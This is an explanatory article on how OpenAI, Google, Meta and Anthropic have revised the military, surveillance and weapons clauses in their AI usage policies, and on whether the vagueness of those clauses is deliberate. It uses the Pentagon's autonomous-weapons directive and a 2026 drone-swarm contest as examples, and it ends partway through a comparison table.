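# How AI developers revise their rules on military, surveillance and weapons use, and whether the vagueness is deliberate

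## What an acceptable use policy is and what gives it force

An acceptable use policy is a developer's published list of what customers may not do with its AI models. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic write these rules themselves and change them when they choose. Most policies forbid harassment and disinformation, and some also restrict weapons work, military use or surveillance. Since 2024 all four companies have rewritten their rules in these last three areas or made exceptions to them. In 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War) pressed its suppliers to allow any lawful use. The importance of such changes depends on how much the published policy controlled to begin with.

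*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) traces AI developers' policies to the rules that employers, schools and libraries set for the computers they provide, and mentions public libraries that forbid patrons to 3D-print untraceable guns. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Developers list prohibited uses because a model that can write almost anything has no natural limit on its use.

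### How a web page becomes binding

A developer's list of forbidden uses binds customers only when it is part of an agreement they have to accept. The kind of agreement depends on how customers get the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their flagship models on servers and sell access under terms of service that include the list. If they catch a customer breaking the policy, they can limit the customer's queries or close the account. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 model, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that people could download them and run their own copies. For Llama 2, the policy is part of a copyright licence rather than terms of service.

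The licence is harder to enforce. Klyman points out that it is unclear whether copyright protects a trained model, and cites a legal analysis according to which a developer cannot sue people who received the model second-hand. A developer also has few ways to see how a model is used on somebody else's machine. Licences still have some effect, because a company with a legal department would probably rather comply than test the question in court.

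Two other kinds of document are easy to confuse with an acceptable use policy. A model card describes the uses a model is and is not intended for, but it is not a contract, so a customer who ignores it breaks no promise. A model behaviour policy sets out what the model itself should do, such as which requests it should refuse. A model may therefore carry out uses that the acceptable use policy forbids, or refuse requests that the policy does not forbid.

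Governments have mostly left the content of these policies to the companies. According to Klyman, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on the models, but not to enforce the policies or ban any particular use. China is stricter, and its February 2024 guidance lists 31 risks that developers must prohibit, including subversion of state power.

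### Thirty policies in April 2024

Klyman's survey gives a baseline for these rules as of spring 2024. Klyman took an existing list of developers and looked for content restrictions in each one's terms of service. If there were none, Klyman checked the licence of the developer's main model, and then any separate document that the terms or licence made binding. The search produced 30 policies, 19 of them from developers headquartered in the United States. Klyman read each policy line by line and noted every distinct use that it prohibited, which came to 127 categories. In a second pass, Klyman gave each developer a 1 for every category that its policy named in near-identical language and a 0 for the rest.

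All 30 developers banned content that breaks the law, but their policies otherwise had little in common. Anthropic prohibited 69 of the 127 uses, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, Meta and Stability AI 44 each, Together seven, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates six. Developers that release their weights listed more prohibitions on average (24.5) than those that keep them closed (20). One explanation Klyman offers is that a developer that cannot enforce its policy against individual users gives up less by adding another ban.

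Only a minority of policies had clauses on weapons or surveillance. While 26 developers prohibited misinformation or disinformation, only seven prohibited weapons-related content: the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Klyman's chart also shows seven policies with a surveillance clause, though the text names five developers (AI2, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI). Klyman gives even fewer examples on military use. AI2 specifically named "military surveillance", and OpenAI had reportedly deleted a line against "military and warfare" that January.

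These counts record only whether a policy mentions a use, so a sweeping ban scores the same 1 as a narrow one. They also depend on the coder's judgment. An earlier web version of *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* named six developers with weapons clauses, and Amazon was not among them. Google is missing from the weapons list because Klyman found no such clause in its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, and the survey did not cover promises that companies made elsewhere. The most reliable finding is that the policies varied. In April 2024 the industry had no standard on weapons or surveillance, so any claim that a developer has since loosened its rules has to be based on that developer's own earlier text.

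### One request, several rulebooks

Suppose an analyst in a military intelligence unit pastes a batch of intercepted messages into a model and asks for a summary. The first place to check whether the developer permits this is its public policy. The version of Google's policy that Klyman read prohibited "tracking or monitoring people without their consent". People whose messages an army intercepts have not consented, so on a plain reading the policy forbade the request. A lawyer for the unit might answer that only the interception counts as monitoring and that summarising text is office work. Most of the other policies in the survey had no surveillance clause, so the question would not come up under them.

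Which terms apply, and whether the developer can learn of the request, depends on how the unit got the model. If the unit downloaded open weights and runs them on a closed network, the licence formally applies, but the developer is unlikely to learn of the request. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the terms of service apply, and the developer can, at least in principle, monitor what its users ask.

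A defence ministry, however, usually negotiates a contract rather than buying on standard terms, and that contract can permit uses the public policy forbids. Klyman raised this possibility for weapons manufacturers in 2024, warning that the developer and its client would know which uses were allowed while regulators and the public would assume the published policy still applied in full. By 2026 the Pentagon was seeking such permission as a general rule. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a January order for a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. If the analyst's unit works under a contract with that clause, Google's sentence about consent, or any other developer's equivalent, may not affect the request.

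Customers often get models through cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, which resell models from many developers and have acceptable use policies of their own. Klyman could not establish how much private agreements between developers and resellers change the developers' policies. Klyman also compared developers' policies in pairs, counting a category as a match if both policies included it or both left it out. Anthropic's policy matched that of each other developer in Amazon's catalogue on fewer than 60 per cent of the categories. A reseller that wanted to honour every developer's policy would have to run several different enforcement systems, and Klyman found little evidence that resellers had adopted the filtering tools already available to them. The analyst could therefore be dealing with a company that did not write the relevant rule and has no system for applying it.

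Developers also train models to refuse some requests and run classifiers, programs that screen inputs and outputs. These safeguards respond to content. A model asked to summarise intercepted messages may refuse if they describe how to build a bomb, even when the request is entirely proper. It will probably summarise family gossip that somebody collected illegally, since nothing in the text shows where it came from or who is asking.

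The US government has also moved to limit what suppliers can do at this level. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump directed national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. This language clearly covers a remote shut-off. It is less clear whether a refusal that the developer trained into the model before delivery counts as a capability to "prevent use".

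The law applies regardless of what the contract allows. The same memorandum forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The law will probably permit the analyst's summary if the messages came from a foreign army's radio network, but it will not if they came from Americans' phones without legal authority, even under a clause that allows all lawful uses. The limits under such a clause therefore depend almost entirely on what the law forbids. For autonomous weapons, that depends largely on a policy that the Pentagon writes for itself.

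### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

That policy is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in 2012. A revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but according to Breaking Defense it imposed no major new limits. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, as well as semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has chosen.

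It does not ban either kind. It mainly requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* summarises the other requirements, which are procedural. The military must test a weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its operators intended, or else break off or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve a covered system before formal development and again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary may waive this review for "urgent military need". A section of the 2026 defence act, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the secretary to report any waiver to Congress within 30 days.

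The word "appropriate" matters for the later disputes. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called it "a flexible term" and explained that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. A commander who decides when, where and why to release a weapon may satisfy the directive's requirement for human judgment without controlling the weapon manually, even if it then finds its own targets. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive leaves open what an appropriate level is and who decides. This openness is US policy, and the government has defended it abroad. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, US delegates at talks in Geneva in March 2026 again declined fixed thresholds, while several other states pressed for binding language on human judgment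 and control. Even allies use different terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists Britain's "appropriate human oversight" alongside NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

A developer's red line can be much stricter than this government standard. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) describes as weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. The Pentagon may field such weapons once its own officials have approved them. A developer that relies on the directive as its safeguard has therefore accepted the Pentagon's view of what is appropriate, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

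The directive also doesn't cover much of what language models do, because it applies only to weapons. The analyst's summary falls outside it even if it helps somebody choose a target. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that the definition should extend to software that selects targets and directs weapons, since the decision to strike is increasingly made there.

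Human Rights Watch wrote in March 2026 that a Pentagon memo on AI from January had "apparently removed" the directive's requirement of appropriate human judgment. "Apparently" is justified, because the memo put speed first but did not reissue the directive, and later accounts still gave January 2023 as the date of its latest update. Trump formally ordered a revision in a memorandum of 5 June, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later to ask how such a quick rewrite would preserve existing safeguards, such as limits on where a weapon may operate and the ability to shut it down.

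The 90 days ended on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon had issued a new text by then, but the 2023 wording was in force when it fell out with Anthropic in February and March. The Arms Control Association reports that a Senate panel has approved a draft that would write one phrase from that wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law. The Pentagon could then no longer delete the phrase on its own, though it would still have wide latitude to decide what is appropriate.

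## The ways a usage rule can be unclear

Critics call both the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and AI developers' policies vague. They use "vague" for at least six different faults, some of which have little to do with the meaning of words. A rule may have an unclear boundary, have two separate readings, or simply be very broad. It may also leave the decision to the developer, fail to mention the subject, or have exceptions that outsiders can't see.

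### Six faults that share a name

A word is vague when it has borderline cases, where people disagree or hesitate about whether it applies. Égré's encyclopedia entry *Vagueness* (2026) gives the example of a man whose height is 180 cm. You can measure him to the millimetre and still not know whether to call him tall. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using the company's services for "weapons development, procurement, or use". Designing a warhead is clearly weapons development, but software that predicts when a fighter jet needs new parts is a borderline case.

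Wording is ambiguous, in the strict sense, when it has distinct readings. The possible meanings of "tall" are close together (over 185 cm, over 186 cm), whereas those of "bat", as Égré points out, are unrelated. OpenAI has published an ambiguous sentence from its Pentagon contract. It says the military will not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". If "human control" means the human judgment that Directive 3000.09 requires, the ban covers every autonomous weapon. If it means hands-on control, which the directive does not require, the ban may cover almost nothing. The red line in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* has no such condition and suggests the broader reading, but only the contract binds the Pentagon.

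A general rule, by contrast, can be clear. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy prohibited "military and warfare" use. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) interpreted this as ruling out any official use by the Defense Department. An officer who wanted help with a procurement form could have predicted that the policy forbade it. A lawyer might still have argued that the ban didn't cover forms, because the policy listed it among activities with a "high risk of physical harm", and paperwork rarely causes any. The rule that replaced the ban was both general and vague. It told users not to harm themselves or others and gave weapons as an example. An OpenAI spokesman called that principle "broad yet easily grasped" but declined to say whether it covered all military use.

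Discretion clauses are unclear in another way, because whether a use is allowed depends on a decision the company has yet to make. OpenAI forbids national security work "without our review and approval", and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company tailor its limits for some government customers if "in Anthropic's judgment" the safeguards are adequate. The wording is easy to understand, but a customer can't tell from it what the company will decide.

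Some policies don't address military, surveillance or weapons use. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with their own policy. The *Usage Policy* for the smaller model has one operative requirement, that users "comply with all applicable law", and does not mention weapons. This suggests that lawful weapons work is allowed, but a reader who knows OpenAI's main policy could easily assume that its weapons ban applies here too.

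Finally, a clear rule may have exceptions that the public can't see. OpenAI's current policy allows it to grant "specific partners case-by-case exceptions" to some of its restrictions, but does not name any partner. As with the private contracts that Klyman warned about, outsiders can't tell from the published policy what a particular contractor may do, though OpenAI does disclose that exceptions are possible.

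### Open texture

No drafter can remove every borderline case. The standard example in legal philosophy is an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park, which H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated in 1958. As Schauer recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications, such as cars, and a "penumbra of uncertainty" around it, which here includes bicycles and toy cars. Fuller replied that language alone never settles a case, and asked about a working military truck that veterans want to mount in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the rule was meant to exclude it. A weapons clause would raise the same doubt if a museum asked a chatbot how to restore a Napoleonic cannon.

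Hart called this feature of rules "open texture". He took the term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who meant that even a word that seems precise can turn out vague when something unforeseen comes along. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, argues that Hart changed the idea and has been misunderstood as a result. On Bix's account, Hart's case for letting judges use discretion rested less on the nature of language than on a policy argument that officials should apply rules in a way that leaves room for judgment.

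Developers have a partial excuse when a rule is unclear about a case they did not foresee. A lawyer who drafted a ban on weapons development in 2022 probably did not picture a language model passing orders to a swarm of drones, and nobody can fairly blame the lawyer for that. The excuse weakens once such a case has arisen and the company has had time to decide whether the rule covers it.

### When a standard is cheaper than a rule

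Drafters may also leave a term open because a precise one costs more to write. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. A rule's content is set before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Much of the content of a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", is set afterwards, when somebody has to judge what a driver did. Rules therefore cost more to write than standards but less to apply.

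Suppose, with invented figures, that a precise weapons rule costs a developer $50,000 to write, mostly for experts and lawyers, and $100 to apply to each doubtful case. A one-line standard costs $5,000 to write, but applying it to each doubtful case costs $1,000 in senior staff time.

| Doubtful cases | Total cost of the precise rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $51,000 | $15,000 |
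| 50 | $55,000 | $55,000 |
| 500 | $100,000 | $505,000 |

The rule breaks even at 50 cases, which is the extra cost of writing it ($45,000) divided by the saving on each case ($900). Below that, the standard is cheaper, and leaving the term open is simply sensible management. Only cases that arise before the next rewrite count. OpenAI's changelog shows updates in February 2023, January 2024, January and October 2025, and October 2026, so a costly definition might have about a year to pay for itself.

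Counting customers' costs makes the precise rule worthwhile sooner. If each doubtful case under the standard also costs the customer $800 in legal advice that the precise rule would make unnecessary, the saving per case rises to $1,700, and the precise rule becomes cheaper overall from the 27th case. For the developer alone, the standard remains cheaper until the 50th. Between those two points, a company that considers only its own budget will keep a rule vaguer than it should be, even without any wish to deceive.

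This defence has limits. Kaplow separates the question of how detailed a law is from the question of when its content is decided, and the old ban on "military and warfare" shows why. It was a rule that was easy to write and apply, but it also blocked harmless uses. A drafter can therefore achieve clarity with little effort by accepting a ban that is too wide. Standards also become clearer over time only if people can find out how earlier cases were decided. Courts publish their judgments, but when a developer settles a doubtful military use in a private email, the next customer learns nothing from the decision.

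### The drone-swarm trial

A 2026 Pentagon contest put OpenAI's weapons clause in this position. On 13 January the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch input into "machine execution" by a fleet of unmanned vehicles. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes sample orders from the guidance to companies, such as "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". The contest has five phases, and according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the later ones include acquiring targets and finally engaging them.

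In February, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two of the defence companies the Pentagon selected for a drone swarm trial. Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. DroneDJ (2026) adds that OpenAI's part in a bid led by Applied Intuition was limited to "mission control".

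A rule on weapons use can leave unclear whether it covers a voice-to-digital tool in a kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, sets out two readings in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*. One considers the model in isolation from the weapon system around it, and the other holds that the tool helps to build a weapon. She thinks companies keep such wording vague deliberately.

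There is a decent case for judging the model separately from the rest of the armed system. The model turns a sentence into a structured command, as it could for a fleet of crop sprayers, and other software flies the drones. If every part of an armed system counted as weapons use, the clause would also cover its maps and maintenance schedules, and would come close to the military ban that OpenAI deleted in 2024. Some defence officials made a similar distinction, telling Bloomberg, according to The Decoder, that generative AI should translate commands and not control how drones behave.

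Those who consider the whole system reply that a swarm is of little use as a weapon if nobody can command it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept in 2024 that it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to warfighting platforms while claiming no part in weapons, because that treats the weapon as separate from its command and control. The Pentagon's description of the contest supports this view. In the Defense Innovation Unit's announcement, its acting deputy director expected the new interface to "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of the vehicles.

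Translation may also involve more than the word suggests. In another sample order in Breaking Defense, the drones are to hold position "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Before they can follow that order, some program has to define what counts as a threat. Under the guidance, the finished orchestrator should also work when jamming cuts it off from its operator. If OpenAI's model writes the condition about threats, it helps determine when the drones stop holding position. If another contractor's software does that, the component reading is much stronger. Public reports don't show how the work is divided, so part of this dispute is about missing facts that rewording the policy wouldn't supply.

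The rest is mostly vagueness rather than ambiguity, because there are many positions between the two readings. Components differ in how close they are to the strike, whether they were made for weapons or for general use, and how much they can affect who gets hit. Égré describes terms as multidimensional when speakers can disagree about which features matter as well as how much of each is enough. "Weapons use" is such a term, and the trial is a borderline case. It is harder to use the component reading to exclude the trial from "weapons development", which appears in the same clause, because the purpose of the contest is to build prototypes.

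All of this assumes that the weapons clause applies. According to Shoker, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg on 12 February that any use of the company's open-source models in the trial would have to comply with its usage policy. That could mean either of two policies, so the assurance was ambiguous in the strict sense. If the model was one of the gpt-oss pair, the policy that came with it only requires users to obey the law, so the question about weapons does not arise and the assurance promised very little on that reading. (OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that those models are text-only, so another program would have to transcribe the speech first.) The main policy covers OpenAI's "services", and it is uncertain whether a model running on a contractor's own machine is a service.

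Google also entered the same contest and had advanced when it withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic had submitted a proposal too. The outcome is still open, and the Pentagon said on 19 November that it would publish the results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

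### What would fix each fault

A definition would have helped most with the weapons clause. Anthropic's current policy forbids customers from developing or operating "software or components" for the operation of weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". The version that ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) recorded in April referred to "weaponization and delivery processes" and did not mention components. Under the new wording, a contractor can't avoid the ban by arguing that the model is only one part of the system. Relaying an order to fire is surely a weapons function, but it is less clear whether moving drones into a line is one. Two worked examples, one permitted and one forbidden, would reduce this uncertainty with little extra work, since the company has to decide such cases anyway.

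Examples help less when a sentence is ambiguous, because the writer has to choose one meaning and state it. In the Pentagon contract, OpenAI could replace "human control" with the directive's own phrase, or drop the condition. For the gpt-oss models, it could add a sentence stating whether the main policy applies. Neither change needs the expert work that makes precise rules expensive, so the economic defence of standards is weak here.

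Adding exceptions to a broad, clear rule can make it less clear. Anthropic's earlier restrictions on law enforcement use had exceptions for back-office tools and some analysis. In its *Usage policy update*, the company acknowledged that these exceptions "occasionally made it difficult to understand which use cases were permitted". It rewrote the passage and said that what was allowed had not changed.

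Definitions can't make a discretion clause clear, because customers would still need the company's approval. Published criteria would let them predict the decision. OpenAI names some factors it considers when granting exceptions, including the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards, but doesn't say what would lead it to refuse. Publishing a few past decisions with reasons would show how it weighs those factors.

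When a developer grants exceptions without disclosing them, wording the public rule more clearly does not help. It may even mislead readers by making them more confident in a ban that does not apply to everyone. The only remedy is to disclose the exceptions. A developer may have to keep a military customer's name secret, but it could still publish how many exceptions it has granted and which prohibitions they lift.

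## Blanket bans on military use and how they were removed

A blanket ban forbids every use in a given field. It is easy to apply, but it blocks work that hardly anyone objects to, such as running a chatbot that books appointments at an army clinic. At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Meta both had such bans. Google had a narrower promise not to build weapons or certain surveillance tools.

In 2025 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI agreed to build AI prototypes for the Pentagon, as Biddle reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). By then OpenAI had deleted its ban and Google had withdrawn its promise. Meta had kept its ban but exempted US national security users.

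### The line OpenAI deleted

In 2023 OpenAI's policy listed disallowed uses under short headings. The version of 15 February 2023 had headings for "Activity that has high risk of physical harm", violations of people's privacy and "High risk government decision-making". By January 2024 the heading on physical harm covered "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On 10 January OpenAI replaced the list with a few principles for all its products and extra rules for particular ones. It dropped the ban on military use, while the new principle on harm gave "develop or use weapons" as an example of a disallowed use.

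The weapons rule became slightly wider, covering the use of weapons as well as their development. Customers could now do military work that didn't involve weapons or injury, such as paperwork, logistics and cyber defence. Intelligence work was less clearly allowed, because an OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the policy did not allow "communications surveillance". An analyst who wanted a summary of intercepted messages no longer faced the ban on military use, but might still be breaking the rule on surveillance.

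OpenAI did not announce that it had deleted the ban on military use. The company wrote in its changelog that it had updated the policy "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", which was accurate but incomplete. The rewrite did add rules for people who build custom chatbots. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, summarised the changes for Open Terms Archive, a project that records how online services alter their terms. Bai noted a ban on profanity in chatbots' names and another on bots for "fostering romantic companionship", and wrote that the universal rules "integrated the preexisting restrictions", although the military ban was missing. When a company reorganises a whole page, nearly every line looks new, so even somebody looking for changes can overlook a deletion. The Intercept spotted this one within days.

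When The Intercept asked about the change, OpenAI spokesman Niko Felix first said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. In a later email, he added that it also wanted to pursue national security work that fitted its mission, and mentioned cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, was more direct in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). She called the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and said many people thought it would rule out uses that matched the company's aims. OpenAI was helping with DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for software that repairs security flaws automatically, and had held early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans.

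OpenAI's appeal to clarity has some merit. The company told The Washington Times (2024) that it "was not clear" whether the old policy would have allowed such projects. A tool that repairs open-source software protects hospitals as much as armies, and suicide prevention is health care. One could reasonably doubt that the ban on "military and warfare" covered either, especially since it appeared under a heading about physical harm. The doubt also mattered in practice, because DARPA had announced its contest in 2023, while the ban was still in force.

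But OpenAI could have settled this with a narrow exception for defensive cybersecurity and health services, and kept the rest of the ban. Deleting the whole ban also opened up logistics, procurement and much operational planning, none of which the company gave as a reason. The policy was still unclear, because outsiders now had to guess which military tasks counted as harming others. A wish to work with the Pentagon explains the deletion better than a wish for clarity does. OpenAI acknowledged within a week that it wanted to work with the Pentagon, but only after The Intercept had found the change.

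Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had worked with OpenAI researchers to write a 2022 paper that flagged the risks of military use. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the old text plainly disallowed military work, whereas the new one emphasised "flexibility and compliance with the law". Much warfare is lawful, so requiring compliance with the law rules out much less than the old text did. Lucy Suchman, the anthropologist who called it disingenuous to separate weapons from their command systems, expected the new wording to let OpenAI support "operational infrastructures" as long as nobody was developing a weapon in the narrow sense. The later defence of OpenAI's part in the drone-swarm trial was similar.

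It is unclear how much the ban had restrained anyone. In 2023 The Intercept asked OpenAI whether it would enforce the rule against the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, and the company would not say. Custom chatbots on OpenAI's site suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT to speed up paperwork. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relays a WIRED report, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had been testing OpenAI's models through Microsoft as far back as 2023. If that is right, deleting the ban had less practical effect than the change in wording suggests. The deletion did allow OpenAI to deal with the Pentagon directly without contradicting its published rules.

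### From no rule to an approval rule

The next changelog entry, dated 29 January 2025, records an update to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws". It doesn't identify the prohibitions or mention military, weapons or surveillance rules.

The revision that took effect on 29 October 2025 was bigger. The software company Databricks hosts a copy of OpenAI's page printed on 3 October, so customers had at least 26 days' notice. The page linked to an explanation and to the previous version. The revision added "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval" to the prohibited uses. It also extended the weapons rule to cover procurement as well as development and use, and specified "conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). The changelog describes the revision as "a universal set of policies across OpenAI products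 and services". As in 2024, that description is true but omits what a defence customer would most want to know.

On paper, the approval clause tightened the policy. Under the wording of January 2024, a defence agency could use OpenAI's services for any task that the rules on weapons, harm and surveillance did not forbid. Under the wording of October 2025, it needed OpenAI's approval first. Comparing only the earliest and latest versions therefore misses the period in between, when the public text was at its loosest. But the Pentagon had already signed its prototype deal in the summer of 2025, so the clause probably had most effect on customers that had not yet negotiated anything with OpenAI.

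The clause also sorted uses by purpose, whereas the old ban sorted them by field. Most people would count anything an army does as "military and warfare", but not all of it serves "national security or intelligence purposes". An army clinic that wants help scheduling appointments could fairly argue that it needs no approval, because its purpose is medical. An accountancy firm that traces a hostile state's money for a spy agency probably does need approval, although the firm has nothing to do with the armed forces. Sorting by purpose is a sensible way to avoid restricting army clinics, but it makes the rule harder to apply, because people can describe the purpose of the same task in several ways.

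The surveillance wording had changed too. OpenAI's spokespeople used the phrase "communications surveillance" in January 2024, but the October 2025 policy omits it and forbids attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". This covers far more than communications and, read literally, still applies to the analyst. The policy also bans real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, and using only personal traits or profiling to predict that someone will commit a crime. These rules are separate from the approval clause, and it is unclear from the text whether approval for an intelligence purpose would lift them.

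The policy also gave no criteria for approval. OpenAI did not change the page in the first half of 2026, while its dealings with the Pentagon were in the news. ConductAtlas (2026) compared the versions of 29 June and 26 July and flagged two sentences as modified, but only the style of the apostrophes had changed. Between those dates, OpenAI had published the criteria elsewhere.

### What approval now means

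OpenAI published *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* on 8 July 2026. According to the document, the company held listening sessions with staff and brought in an outside expert, David Kris, to help run the process. The resulting principles apply to existing partnerships, including the one with the Pentagon. Under them, OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment and accountability, or uses that evade legal obligations or oversight.

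OpenAI's principles on the use of force are far from a ban on warfare. OpenAI states that they do not "categorically exclude" offensive military operations and that targeting is "not categorically disallowed". Systems that automate substantial parts of targeting get "heightened scrutiny". Reviewers should then consider the system's role, how close it is to the use of force and whether people can manage it effectively.

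OpenAI defines "appropriate human judgment", a vague phrase from the Pentagon's own directive, in more detail than one might expect. A person need not approve every action that a system takes, but people must make informed decisions about the type of target, the limits on time and area, and the constraints under which the system operates. As under the directive, a weapon that picks its own targets could be allowed if a commander had set those limits properly. There is a decent argument for drawing the line here. OpenAI points out that the same operation can be described as offensive or defensive, so a rule that allowed only defence would encourage people to describe their operations as defensive. The drawback is that whole categories which the 2023 policy excluded in three words now depend on a judgment about each system.

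OpenAI expects those judgments to make the principles clearer over time, and compares them to "case law". But its promise to share the precedents "with the company", subject to legal and security obligations, does not extend to the public. Customers drafting applications and interested citizens would therefore not learn how OpenAI had decided earlier cases, including what, if anything, "heightened scrutiny" had stopped.

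On 21 October OpenAI posted a new usage policy, in force since 20 November, that refers to these principles and extends the approval clause to law enforcement. The October 2025 policy required human review of high-stakes decisions in law enforcement and banned some kinds of profiling, but a detective could use ChatGPT to tidy up a burglary report without asking anyone. Read literally, the new policy requires approval for that too, so either OpenAI intends to review such uses or it won't apply the clause as written.

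The rule on high-stakes automation also became stricter. It used to forbid automating "high-stakes decisions" without human review in areas such as national security. It now covers "high-stakes actions", which include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect somebody's rights or safety, and it names intelligence alongside national security and law enforcement. This matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, because a contractor can no longer say that the model took a step but made no decision.

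The important addition for defence partners is the paragraph headed "OpenAI-approved use", which allows case-by-case exceptions. Under the October 2025 text, OpenAI's approval lifted only the restriction on national security uses. The weapons rule was separate and made no provision for approval, so an approved customer who worked on a weapon still broke the public policy, unless a private contract had already changed the terms. The new paragraph gives OpenAI a published way to grant exceptions. The policy does not list which restrictions OpenAI may lift, but they very likely include the weapons rule. If targeting is not categorically disallowed, then either it does not count as weapons use, which is hard to believe, or some partners can get an exception to the weapons rule.

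The same doubt applies to the surveillance rules. The policy states that users may "never" use OpenAI's services for real-time biometric identification in public. Further down it allows exceptions, without specifying whether they can apply to a rule that uses the word "never". All customers, including approved ones, must respect the limits on human judgment and mass domestic surveillance in the principles. Those limits are narrower than the privacy rules in the policy. For instance, the principles accept foreign intelligence collection "under appropriate limits", so the analyst with the intercepted messages now has a way to get permission, even though the people who sent them haven't authorised anything.

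OpenAI gave more notice of this version than of any earlier one discussed here. Its advance notice, *We’re updating our Usage Policies* (2026), and its later summary, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), both mention the national security principles and the approval requirements. Neither lists the new power to grant exceptions, nor does the changelog. In the press, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) led instead with a rule for services that resell access to OpenAI's models.

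The table sets the wording of each version beside the changelog. It omits the update of January 2025, whose entry names no clause.

| In force | Military or national security work | Weapons | What the changelog mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 10 January 2024 | Bans "military and warfare" | Bans "weapons development" | More specific guidance on high-risk industries (February 2023) |
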